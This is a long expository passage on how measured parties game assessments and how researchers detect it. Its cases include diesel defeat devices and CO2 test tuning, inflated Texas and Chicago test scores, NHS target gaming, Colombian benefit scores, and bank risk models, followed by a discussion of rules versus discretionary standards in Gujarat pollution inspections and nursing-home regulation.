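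That test left a good deal open. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019) lists "flexibilities" that some manufacturers exploited, such as the choice of tyres and tyre pressure, the weight of the test car, the adjustment of the brakes, and switching off parts such as the alternator, which charges the battery. Each makes the car a little easier to move or relieves the engine of some work. The test also ignored optional equipment. The auditors reproduce ICCT estimates of how far official figures drifted from real ones:

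| Year | Official CO₂ (g/km) | Estimated real CO₂ (g/km) | Real figure above official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2005 | 163 | 183 | 12% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2016 | 118 | 165 | 40% |

Official emissions fell by 52 grams over the period and real emissions by 17, so about two-thirds of the apparent progress happened only in the laboratory. The real figures come from drivers who record their fuel use on a German website. These drivers may not be typical, but that could explain the trend only if they had become less typical every year. The gap began to widen before 2009, so the EU's binding targets cannot be the whole cause, though they probably widened it further. The European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024) concludes that real emissions from new cars did not fall between 2009 and 2019,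 mainly because manufacturers concentrated on reducing emissions in the laboratory.

Tuning cars to the test can leave buyers worse or better off. They spend more on fuel than the official figures led them to expect, and may choose the wrong car, but they may also pay less for it. Suppose a maker can meet its target either with better engines, which cost €1,500 per car and save the owner €1,000 in fuel, or by tuning the car to the test, which costs €100 and saves no fuel. If competition passes these costs on in full, the better engine leaves the buyer €500 worse off and the tuning only €100, so the buyer gains €400 from being misled. If the better engine cost less than €1,100, the buyer would lose from being misled. Either way, the tuned car does nothing for the people the target was meant to protect from climate change, and a manufacturer that improves its engines has higher costs than rivals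 that tune to the test.

A new laboratory test became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. It lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres at higher speeds and takes optional equipment into account. The European Court of Auditors found that it closed many of the loopholes and narrowed the gap between laboratory and road emissions.

It also produced gaming in the opposite direction. The EU planned to set its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from a starting point based on the new test, so a manufacturer could make its future targets easier by reporting high emissions now. In 2018 the Commission checked 114 vehicles and found that manufacturers' declared CO₂ figures were on average about 4.5% higher than the measured ones, and up to 15% higher in one case. It decided to calculate the starting point from measured values instead.

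### What counts as a defeat device?

The limit on nitrogen oxides is a fixed criterion, but enforcing the ban on defeat devices requires judgment, because a car's emission controls legitimately change with conditions, for example while a cold catalyst warms up. An assessor has to judge why the controls weaken and whether the reason is good enough. Both American and EU law let a manufacturer weaken the controls in normal use when necessary for purposes such as starting the engine or protecting it from damage.

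European manufacturers relied heavily on the exception for preventing engine damage. Almost all of them reduced exhaust gas recirculation in cold weather, arguing that moisture would otherwise condense inside the engine. Bernard and colleagues accept that condensation is a real problem but not that it justifies these settings. Condensation depends on the temperature of the air entering the cylinders, which depends on how warm the engine is and how hard it has been working. A well-designed system would estimate that temperature and reduce recirculation only when necessary. Outside temperature is a crude substitute, but it suits manufacturers because the test takes place in a warm laboratory, where the cold-weather reduction doesn't apply.

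Manufacturers also argued that emissions are hard to control when an engine is restarted while still hot, because its state is poorly defined. American data make this difficult to believe. Diesel cars in the United States emitted on average only 15% as much nitrogen oxide after a hot start as after a cold one, because a warm catalyst starts working almost at once. Most European diesels emitted more after a hot start than after a cold one, and the European test began with a cold engine.

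Other settings depended on how long the car had been running. In the Fiat 500X, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum found code that essentially switched off the nitrogen oxide trap once the engine had burned 1.3 litres of fuel, about twice what it burned in the official test.

Bernard and colleagues tested two Mercedes C-Class diesels to see how an outsider could identify such settings. The cars passed the official test with emissions 15% below the limit, and the team then changed the conditions step by step. Emissions rose to 1.5 times the limit with the air conditioning on, 2.6 times with a hot start, 8.3 times in normal driving at 2–7 °C, and 20 times in a more demanding city cycle at 0 °C. The researchers suspected several defeat devices but could not prove that any was illegal, because they had no power to make the manufacturer explain its design.

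European regulators had that power but seldom used it well. The American and European definitions were too similar to explain the difference in enforcement. The EPA had issued six guidance documents on acceptable reasons for weakening the controls, and one ruled out settings that a car needed only because its parts were inferior. The EU published no guidance until 2017. European regulators had little expertise of their own in engine design, and Bernard and colleagues report that these regulators usually accepted what manufacturers told them. So a rule based on purpose gave little protection where regulators could not evaluate manufacturers' excuses, even though such a rule looks harder to game than a numerical limit.

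The EU's Court of Justice later rejected the broad reading of the exception. In December 2020 it ruled that software which systematically improves emission control during approval tests is a defeat device, and that a manufacturer cannot justify it as a way to prevent the engine from clogging or ageing. In July 2022 it applied the ban to software that kept the controls fully effective only between 15 and 33 °C. It held that the exception cannot cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year in normal driving.

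By then most of the cars were already on the road. The European Court of Auditors found in 2019 that no member state had penalised a manufacturer for breaking the approval rules themselves. Several had imposed fines under other laws, and Volkswagen had agreed to pay the German state of Lower Saxony €1 billion. Courts have since sent former Volkswagen managers to prison. ICCT (2025) argues that the Court of Justice's rulings give authorities grounds to reinvestigate other manufacturers, because many of the prohibited strategies used to be common. It estimates that 16 million diesel cars with suspiciously high emissions are still in use in Europe.

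### Testing on the road

The EU had begun work on a road test in 2011, and the scandal sped it up. All new cars have had to meet its limits since September 2019. A driver takes the car through a town, along rural roads and onto a motorway in real traffic, while portable instruments like those the West Virginia University team used measure its emissions. Average nitrogen oxide emissions must stay below a limit for the whole trip and for the urban part. For diesel cars, the Commission originally proposed a first-stage limit of 128 milligrams per kilometre, but the limit adopted was 168, about twice the laboratory limit of 80. The road limit fell to 114 in 2021.

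Before the road test, European diesels built to the two most recent standards emitted an average of about 800 and 450 milligrams on the road. By November 2018, 463 diesel types on sale in Germany had passed the test at 168 milligrams or less, more than 60% below even the lower of those averages. The European Court of Auditors attributes the reduction mainly to better exhaust treatment, without which the cars could not have passed. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because 168 is a limit for trips that meet the test's conditions, not an average for everyday driving. But car makers would have to game the road test very extensively to cancel out an improvement this large.

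The road test leaves some room for gaming. It excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C, so a manufacturer could weaken the emissions controls in those conditions. A car could also detect the test from signs such as the open boot, the instruments on its tow hook or the order of town, country and motorway driving. American regulators now run additional road tests and keep their methods secret.

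A manufacturer could even exploit the averaging without the car detecting that it was being tested. The urban part of the test is usually more than 33 kilometres long. Suppose a car emits 400 milligrams per kilometre for the first 10 kilometres and 65 for the next 23. It averages about 167 and passes, just below the original limit. But the average city trip in Germany is 10 kilometres, so on a typical journey the car would emit 400 milligrams per kilometre. Bernard and colleagues note that the ICCT presented evidence of this kind of behaviour to the Commission in 2018. The ICCT also finds that some newer diesels certified to the strictest standards still emit two to four times the limit.

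For CO₂, the official figure still comes from the laboratory. Real emissions from new cars began to fall significantly in 2020, but the European Court of Auditors attributes this mainly to electric cars and found no reduction in cars with combustion engines. It also remains concerned about plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that can be charged from the mains. Their official rating depends on an assumption about how far people drive on the battery. If a hybrid emits 160 grams per kilometre on its engine and is assumed to cover three-quarters of its distance on electricity, its official figure is 40 grams. An owner who covers only a quarter of the distance on electricity will emit 120. The manufacturer can therefore measure everything correctly and still get a rating that is wrong by a factor of three, and it has little reason to challenge the assumption.

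The EU can now detect such errors. New cars carry meters that record how much fuel they use, and the Commission has been collecting the readings since 2022. It can therefore compare official and real consumption for cars registered from 2021 onwards without relying on volunteers who log their fuel on a website.

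## What happens to school scores, hospital targets and bank risk models when they carry consequences?

Researchers who suspect gaming in schools, hospitals and banks have to look for it indirectly. A fuel meter can show how far a car's real consumption is from its official figures, but no instrument measures how much a pupil has learned or how risky a loan is. Researchers can instead compare results with an audit measure, search for patterns that honest work would rarely produce, look for bunching at a threshold, or wait to see whether a prediction comes true.

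### Comparing two tests

In the 1990s pupils in Texas made such large gains on the state's test that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected how the state judged teachers and principals, and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) checked the gains against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the country. NAEP produces no results for individual schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

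The two tests use different scales, so Klein and colleagues expressed each gain in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. For comparison, third graders in small classes in Tennessee scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher in reading than those in large ones. Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, much the same as in the rest of the country. In fourth-grade maths, the NAEP gains of 0.25 to 0.43 were well above the national average, but the gains on the state test were larger still.

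The results of the two tests differed most on the gap between black and white pupils. In 1998 white fourth graders in Texas scored a standard deviation higher than black fourth graders in NAEP reading, a slightly wider gap than in 1994. On the state test the gap was about half as large and had been shrinking fast. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time on test preparation. The state test may also have been too easy to show how far ahead the best pupils were. But that would have held down the gains on the state test, so it cannot explain why they were so large.

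Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the other two (correlations of 0.71 to 0.88), but their averages on the state test had almost no relation to these results (−0.07 to 0.21). Yet individual pupils who did well on the state test tended to do well on the other tests. This is what Frankel and Kartik's model would predict if schools differed greatly in how well they prepared pupils for the state test. But the 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

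Their paper came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how it seemed to contradict an earlier study, also from RAND, that had celebrated Texas's progress on NAEP. But the earlier study compared Texas with other states after allowing for pupils' backgrounds, whereas Klein and colleagues asked whether the state test measured progress accurately. Texas could therefore have had better schools than most states and still have had inflated scores on the state test.

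Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP, the national assessment. The testing researcher Daniel Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the comparison showed the state gains were "bogus".

State tests still show faster progress than NAEP, though the difference has shrunk. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared 628 pairs of two-year changes between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic, and put the difference at about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, compared with about 0.08 in earlier studies. If a state kept the same test for ten years, the difference would add up to about 0.25 standard deviations, the size of the Tennessee class-size effect. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because state tests cover skills that NAEP does not.

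NAEP results are also rather imprecise for any single state. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, and the usual error in a state's two-year change is about 0.046 standard deviations, almost as large as the average discrepancy. NAEP can therefore show that state tests as a group exaggerate progress relative to NAEP, but it can seldom show that one state's test does so over two years. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability* describes a research project that would put audit questions into the high-stakes test itself, so that researchers could find inflated scores in individual schools.

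### Teaching, coaching and cheating

Good teaching should raise pupils' scores on both the high-stakes test and an audit test. Coaching them in the format of the high-stakes test, or altering their answers, raises mainly their scores on that test. Researchers can therefore use an audit test to tell good teaching from coaching or cheating, but not to tell coaching from cheating.

"Teaching to the test" can mean teaching the material or coaching pupils for particular questions. Suppose the curriculum includes percentages, and every year the test asks for the price of a coat after a discount. A teacher who explains percentages thoroughly prepares her pupils for that question and many others. If she only drills them in discounts, they may get full marks and still be unable to work out the interest on a loan. This can happen even though the question is fair and comes straight from the curriculum,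 which is why Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that matching a test to the curriculum is not enough to prevent inflated scores.

Texas made coaching easy by publishing the questions after each test and using similar wording, graphics and types of question the next year. Some schools hired outside contractors to help with preparation. Klein and colleagues think this kind of coaching is a plausible explanation for the gap between the two tests, but they did not observe lessons and say they don't know the cause.

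### Altered answer sheets

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for signs that teachers had changed their pupils' answers in a multiple-choice test that Chicago pupils took every year. They used the answers to each question from 1993 to 2000, for more than 40,000 classes. One sign was that a class's scores jumped in one year and then rose very little, or fell, in the next, because altered answers don't help a pupil in later tests. The other was an odd pattern of answers. If all fifteen pupils in a weak class give the same correct answers to the last and hardest five questions, somebody has probably helped them.

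Suspicious answers and extreme swings in scores can each have an innocent explanation, so Jacob and Levitt looked at how often they occurred together. In most of the data the two were only weakly related. But among classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with extreme swings rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating, and estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4–5% of classes each year.

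The true figure is probably higher, because Jacob and Levitt's method misses many cases of cheating. When they altered real answer sheets to test it, the method caught fewer than 60% of cases in which they changed six answers for half of a class, and 4% when they changed three answers for a quarter of the class. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated excellent teachers who produced gains as large as six questions for half the class.

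In 2002 the Chicago school system gave them a chance to check by having over 100 classes take another version of the official test a few weeks later, under conditions that made it impossible for teachers to cheat. The table shows pupils' average gain in points since spring 2001 on the official test and on the retest.

| Type of class | Reading: official | Reading: retest | Maths: official | Maths: retest |
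|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| No large gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The average Chicago class gained 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in maths on the official test. Classes with large gains and suspicious answers lost most of their advantage on the retest, while classes with large gains and normal answers kept theirs. The classes in the second row looked ordinary on the official test, so an inspector looking only for surprising gains would have missed them. The retest showed that they had made about half the normal progress, which suggests that their teachers had cheated to hide poor teaching.

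Teachers also cheated more when scores carried consequences. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and soon began to hold back pupils who missed minimum scores. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or better ones. The threat of replacing staff was apparently enough to prompt cheating, since Chicago did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation during the period. Teachers cheated most for pupils somewhat below the national average, who were most likely to reach the norm with a little help.

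### Pupils near the pass mark

Honest teachers had a reason to concentrate on the same pupils. The federal No Child Left Behind law of 2001 required schools to get enough pupils to a proficiency standard. In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) compared the scores of Chicago fifth graders under the law with those of an earlier group that had similar scores in third grade. Pupils in the middle of the range did better than their predecessors. The weakest did no better in reading or maths, and the evidence on the strongest was mixed. Results from the city's own 1996 reform were similar. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of standard determines how teachers divide their time between pupils of different abilities.

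Suppose that 40 of a school's 100 pupils already pass, 20 are just below the pass mark and 40 are far below it. The school can raise its pass rate from 40% to 60% by concentrating on the 20, without teaching the weakest 40 anything more. An audit test might well confirm that the 20 had learned something. But a parent would probably take the higher pass rate to mean that the school had improved for everyone, and a researcher would have to compare pupils at every level to see that only some had benefited.

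### Bunching around a threshold

English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of possibly life-threatening calls within eight minutes. From 2002 it was central to the government's public "star ratings" of the services, and chief executives of organisations with no stars risked losing their jobs. Reported performance improved dramatically. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that inspectors plotted the individual response times. When a service records its times honestly, the number of responses falls unevenly but gradually as the minutes pass. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes, as though somebody had reclassified the responses that took between eight and nine. The inspectors found evidence that a third of services had "corrected" their times in this way.

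The spike is strong evidence because an ambulance crew can hurry but cannot control the traffic well enough to arrive repeatedly with seconds to spare. Waiting times in hospital emergency departments, which had a four-hour target, also peaked at the limit, though less sharply. That peak is harder to interpret because staff can choose whom to deal with next, so they may really have hurried to see patients before the deadline. Bunching is good evidence that people are responding to a threshold, but it doesn't by itself show whether the service or the records changed.

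Other tactics leave no spike. Ambulance services classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls as life-threatening, and the rules were unclear about when timing should start. Some hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident they could see them within four hours of admitting them to the department. Others met a limit on the time patients spent on trolleys by moving the trolleys into hallways and calling them beds. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits, so the measured waits were shorter than usual.

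*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) shows how bunching can begin in the scores that Colombia's government used to decide which families were poor enough for benefits such as subsidised health insurance. Municipal officials organised interviews about each family's housing, education and possessions, and a formula turned the answers into a score between 0 and 100, with low scores meaning poverty. For many programmes the threshold was 47. At first the distribution of scores was smooth across the threshold. After the government released the formula to local officials in the late 1990s, a sharp break appeared exactly there, with too many families on the qualifying side.

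The threshold existed before the break appeared, so it cannot have been the whole cause. The timing suggests that officials needed to know the formula before they could adjust a family's answers just enough. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which fits the idea that local politicians used the benefits to win votes.

### Banks that predict their own losses

A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Under international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, banks could apply to use their own statistical models to help set the amount. The main input is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. On the regulators' standard assumptions, a bank needs about €9.20 of capital for a €100 loan to a large company with a 2% probability of default, and about €7.40 if the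 probability is 1%. Capital is expensive, so a bank saves money by reporting a lower probability.

Anyone with the data can later check a forecast of this kind against what happened. Behn, Haselmann and Vig did so for German loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022) and found that borrowers defaulted more often than the banks' models had predicted, by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Where a model's predictions average 1%, an error of that size means the true risk is one and a half to two times the reported risk.

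Behn and colleagues found that banks underestimated the risk of loans whose capital requirements depended on the model, but not of loans at the same banks that were still under the older, fixed requirements. They could compare the two groups because the banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. The financial crisis could have made honest forecasts look too low, but it is unlikely to explain the difference because both groups went through it. The underestimation was also greater at banks that had more to gain from it. Banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated, which suggests that their lending staff knew these loans were riskier than the banks reported to the regulator.

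Comparing predictions with outcomes works for loans because defaults are fairly common. If a bank makes 10,000 similar loans and predicts a 1% default rate, it expects about 100 defaults in a year, and 200 would suggest the prediction was too low. But a regulator could wait decades for enough evidence about a disaster that happens once in fifty years. Even with loans the evidence arrives late, and a bank that has underestimated its risk operates with too little capital in the meantime.

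### Did the targets also produce real gains?

The case for targets in England rests largely on a comparison with the rest of the United Kingdom. All four countries had a publicly funded health service and similar aims, but only England combined its targets with public star ratings and a threat to managers' jobs. In March 2003, almost no patients in England had been waiting more than twelve months for a planned hospital admission, according to the official figures. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The London School of Economics, where Bevan was a professor, says that funding and performance goals remained broadly similar across the countries, so extra money is less likely to explain the difference.

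Bevan (2009), who had helped to document the gaming, argues in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that targets led to real improvements in care. Some of the waiting-list figures were false. Auditors reported in 2001 that nine hospital organisations had inappropriately adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In 2002 another audit body made spot checks at 41 organisations and found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. If those 41 were typical, falsified records probably account for only part of the difference between England and its neighbours.

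Emergency departments provide a more direct check, because patients can say how long they waited. In 2002–03 only 69% of patients in an independent survey reported spending less than four hours there, although the official figure was at least 90% in most hospitals. By 2004–05 the official figure was 96% and the survey figure had risen to 77%. The official figures were therefore much too high, but patients also reported an improvement. The National Audit Office found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

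*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares calls that counted towards the main target with calls that did not. It reports that three of 32 English services met the eight-minute target for the most urgent calls in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 did in 2004–05. Less urgent calls had no eight-minute target, and the services' performance on them hardly changed. These calls had a longer limit that counted for much less in the ratings, and the number of services that reached 95% of them within it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to seven in 2004–05.

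This is roughly what the multitask model predicts. The faster responses may not have been real, since services could also falsify times for the calls that mattered most. But the other countries' results suggest that a target without serious consequences achieved little. When the Welsh service missed its 75% target, the government there lowered it to 65% and then to 60%.

Bevan and Hamblin argue that managers are unlikely to take a performance measure seriously if they have no incentive to game it. In a Wisconsin experiment they cite, researchers published safety ratings for one group of hospitals, sent ratings privately to the managers of a second group and gave a third group nothing. The hospitals with public ratings made significantly greater efforts to improve. Their share of patients didn't change, and the managers of low-rated hospitals seem to have acted out of concern for their reputations.

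An institution can make a real improvement on a target while harming people the target does not cover. One major English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. New patients did see a doctor sooner, but the hospital's incident records showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years because of the cancellations and delays, and the true number was probably higher.

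The best evidence of a real gain therefore comes from people with no stake in the official figure, such as the patients in the survey or the Chicago pupils who took the retest. Researchers also need to check what the target leaves out. The English government did too little of both. Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit of the reported improvements, although the assessed organisations supplied much of the data. They note that ministers had a reason not to look closely at figures that made their policy look successful.

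England later redesigned the ambulance targets. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* explains that patients not in immediate need had no target and sometimes waited several hours. After consulting ambulance staff and patients' groups, a review team replaced the eight-minute target with a seven-minute one based on when the right vehicle arrives.

### What the cases have in common

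In each of these cases, the assessed party knew or could closely predict how the assessor would calculate the result, and had a lot to gain from improving it. It usually did some of the measuring too. Teachers gave the Texas test to their own pupils, ambulance services recorded their own response times, municipal officials in Colombia ran the interviews, and German banks built the models that set their capital requirements.

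The studies provide some evidence on each of these conditions separately. In Colombia, bunching appeared once officials knew the formula. In Chicago, cheating rose in the classes where the stakes had risen most. It was also about 50% more common where teachers tested their own pupils than where they swapped classes.

Having outsiders do the measuring would curb only some kinds of gaming. Altering an answer sheet or a response time would be much harder, and a bank could no longer choose a convenient model. But a teacher who knows what a test is like and has a reason to care about the result can still coach pupils for it, or neglect those who have no chance of passing, even if an outsider gives and marks it.

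## When has an assessor's judgment worked better than a fixed rule?

People who favour discretionary judgment argue that a party cannot game a threshold it does not know, just as a teacher cannot coach pupils for a test without some idea of what will be on it. For example, a depot might keep 49 tonnes of solvent because sprinklers become compulsory at 50. If the law instead required precautions in proportion to the risk of fire, the manager could not be sure that 49 tonnes was acceptable, and the surest way to satisfy an inspector would be to make the depot safer. The inspector could also respond to risks that the law's drafters did not foresee, such as a new solvent that ignites more easily.

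Some assessed parties seem to agree that fixed rules can be gamed. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) sum up the attitude of American nursing-home managers with the quotation "Give us the rules and we'll play the game."

### What rules and standards cost

*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the usual account of the trade-off between rules and standards, which it distinguishes by when a law gets its content. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a *rule* because the legislature decides what counts as too fast before anyone drives, while a ban on "excessive" speed is a *standard* because a court decides afterwards. A fixed criterion is a kind of rule, and an assessor who applies a standard exercises discretionary judgment.

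A rule usually costs more to write because the authority has to work out the right answer in advance, even for cases that may never arise. A standard usually costs more to use because each party has to predict the assessor's decision and the assessor has to decide each case afresh. Suppose a rule costs £500,000 to write and £1,000 per case to apply, while a standard costs £20,000 to write and £5,000 per case. The rule is cheaper only if there are more than 120 cases. A rule suits speeding, which is common and varies little from case to case, while a standard suits conduct that is rare or varies a great deal.

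People are also more likely to obey a rule than a standard, because it's cheaper to find out what a rule requires. A small firm that wants to obey a standard but can't afford a lawyer may take too few precautions, or waste money on too many.

Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate question from when its content is decided. A rule can be subtle, although people tend to compare crude rules with subtle standards. The sprinkler law could vary its threshold with the type of solvent, the age of the building and the distance to the nearest house. It would then fit the risk better, but managers would have more thresholds to stay just below.

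This account is mainly about the cost of information, and gaming changes the calculation. If gaming the rule did £4,000 of harm per case, the rule would cost as much per case as the standard and would never recover the extra expense of writing it. But this assumes that nobody games the standard and that the assessor applying it usually gets the answer right.

### Choosing which factories to inspect

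The best experimental evidence on assessors' choices comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the pollution control board sends inspectors to sample factories' waste water and emissions. The board can order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off. It had too few staff to carry out the minimum number of inspections the rules prescribe, so it chose which plants to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments, says that officials with this freedom might pursue their own aims but might also concentrate on the worst polluters.

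In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this on 960 plants with the board's cooperation. They gave the board the resources to inspect a random half of the plants twice as often, but did not let it choose where the extra inspections went. Every plant in this group was sure to be visited in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another visit in each later quarter. The other 480 plants stayed under the usual system. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a report came from.

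The extra inspections achieved little. In a supplement to the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that when their own surveyors took readings at the end, about 61% of those from plants under the usual system were within the legal limit. Doubling the inspections raised that share by about 4 percentage points, which is barely distinguishable from chance, and hardly changed average pollution. The share of readings below five times the limit rose by only about 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Any improvement seems to have come from plants that were already close to complying.

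Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections did so little because they went to the wrong plants. Random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose, and the board was more likely to act on a high reading than on a low one. But even when a plant's last reading was more than five times the limit, the board took no further action about 70% of the time at any given stage of its dealings with the plant, compared with about 85% when the reading was within the limit.

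The researchers then built a model to separate the effect of adding inspections from that of removing the board's choice. In the model, the board sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. Each plant weighs the cost of running its cleaning equipment against the penalty it expects. The researchers used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. They found that the board targeted its visits aggressively. Half the plants got fewer than one a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In simulations, inspections assigned by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

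The board also seems to have known things that its own measurements didn't show. It never saw the surveyors' final readings, yet over the following year it inspected the plants with high readings more often. Under the usual system, plants that exceeded five times the limit got about 0.7 more inspections than compliant plants, when the average was 1.4. The general pattern was just as strong after the researchers allowed for the board's own recent readings. Perhaps inspectors had heard complaints from neighbours or remembered that a plant was badly run, information that a formula based on past readings would not have included.

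The threefold figure depends on the model, and the experiment could not test it directly because it added random visits to the board's own instead of replacing them. Random inspection is also an easy standard to beat. Aggressive targeting doesn't prove that a regulator is well informed, because in the simulations a regulator that knows little does best by concentrating its visits on the few plants that look worst, while a better-informed one spreads them more widely. Duflo and colleagues judged the Gujarat board's information to be poor and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A separate experiment in Gujarat, which removed a conflict of interest among the plants' auditors, cut pollution by 28%, according to EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago.

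The experiment restricted only the board's choice of whom to inspect. The limits on pollution were fixed, and a plant could know exactly what reading it needed. So the study supports giving an assessor freedom to decide where to look for violations of a fixed limit. It didn't test letting officials also decide case by case how much pollution is too much.

### Nursing homes with 31 standards or a thousand

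Australian nursing-home inspectors had wide freedom to use their judgment. After a series of scandals, Australia introduced 31 very broad standards in 1987, which governments had negotiated with the industry, unions and consumer groups. One called for a homelike environment, and another for staff to respect residents' dignity.

The United States had gone in the opposite direction. Nursing-home operators complained that vague standards led to inconsistent ratings, and consumer groups complained that nobody could enforce such standards, so officials kept dividing broad standards into narrower ones. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal standards. Most inspectors also checked state regulations, which brought the total to over a thousand.

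Braithwaite and Braithwaite, two Australian social scientists, expected ratings under their country's nursing-home standards to be arbitrary. To check, they and their colleagues sent an experienced nurse into about 50 homes while an official team of two or three was inspecting them. The nurse and the team were not allowed to discuss the standards during the visit, and each rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action before they compared notes. Their total scores for the homes had a correlation of 0.93. They gave the same rating on the homelike environment, which nobody had expected inspectors to rate consistently, in 88% of homes.

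American studies found much less agreement. In Wisconsin, state and federal teams visited the same 20 homes about a month apart, and only 8% of the deficiencies they cited appeared in both reports. In Tennessee, a second team arrived a day after the first left and cited only 25% of the regulations the first had cited. Agreement was highest in 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts, where two teams inspected at the same time and 58% of the deficiencies appeared in both reports. Homes in Wisconsin and Tennessee may have fixed some problems between visits, but the later teams found more problems than the earlier ones, so this is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

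These percentages are not directly comparable with the Australian ones, which also count agreement that a home met a standard. Suppose two American teams each cite 20 out of 500 standards and have 5 citations in common. Each team has confirmed only 25% of the other's citations, yet they agree on 470 of the 500 standards, or 94%.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite recognized part of this problem and noted that homes failed 12 of the 31 Australian standards more often than they passed them, and that the nurse and the team agreed about failures as often as about passes. A real difference between the countries therefore seems likely, though its size is uncertain. The studies were small, and the Braithwaites conceded that their conclusion "may simply not be true". They also suspected serious inconsistency between Australian states, which their study did not measure.

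Their explanation is based on observing 103 inspections in the two countries. No American inspector could check a thousand regulations, so a team looked for problems, searched for regulations to cite them under, and ticked the rest as met without discussion. One manager said that a pharmacist would find pharmacy deficiencies and a lawyer would find violations of patients' rights. The same problem might produce three citations or none, depending on how hard the team searched and how severe it wanted to be. The extra regulations that legislators had written to reduce inspectors' discretion therefore increased it.

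An Australian team could go through its evidence on all 31 standards. It then had to explain its ratings to the home's managers, and if the home appealed against enforcement action, a review panel saw the team's worksheets.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also argue that broad standards are harder to game. If nursing-home inspectors count how many residents attend each activity, they write, managers will wheel in sleeping residents to raise the numbers. American managers described creating paperwork to match whatever the inspectors had to check. Australian managers had no fixed list of checks to work from. Inspectors there judged the food by asking residents whether they liked it, rather than by trying to agree on what good food was. Managers of nursing-home chains complained that the same meals passed in one home and failed in another, but the inspectors were applying the standard consistently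 if the residents of the two homes had different tastes.

Detailed instructions could also stop inspectors from acting on what they saw. In one New York evaluation, an inspector was supposed to assess a pressure sore from the patient's chart, but watched the treatment and found that the care was inadequate and the sore was getting worse. A colleague reached a different conclusion, and the evaluators attributed the disagreement to the first inspector doing more than the instructions required. Until 1990 American inspectors also had to select residents at random, and some secretly added neglected residents they had met on their rounds. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concluded that inspectors are more likely to find serious problems if they can follow leads. Duflo and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion in Gujarat.

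But two inspectors can agree and both be wrong. American inspectors checked how staff gave out medicines and often found errors in 10% or more of cases, while Australian inspectors consistently missed such problems because they did not look closely enough. A home that deceived the official team might also have deceived the nurse who was there at the same time, so the high correlation is weak evidence about gaming. The Australian standards also had unusually wide support. About 93% of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on them, and when directors rated their own homes, their total scores correlated at 0.88 with the inspectors'.

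The American writer Philip Howard has used the Australian reform to argue for giving officials in general more discretion. According to the Star Tribune's account of his book *The Rule of Nobody*, the homes improved measurably once staff could think for themselves. The comparison of ratings supports a more modest claim, that inspectors can apply broad standards consistently if they have few of them and discuss each one.

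### Accounting by numbers or by principle

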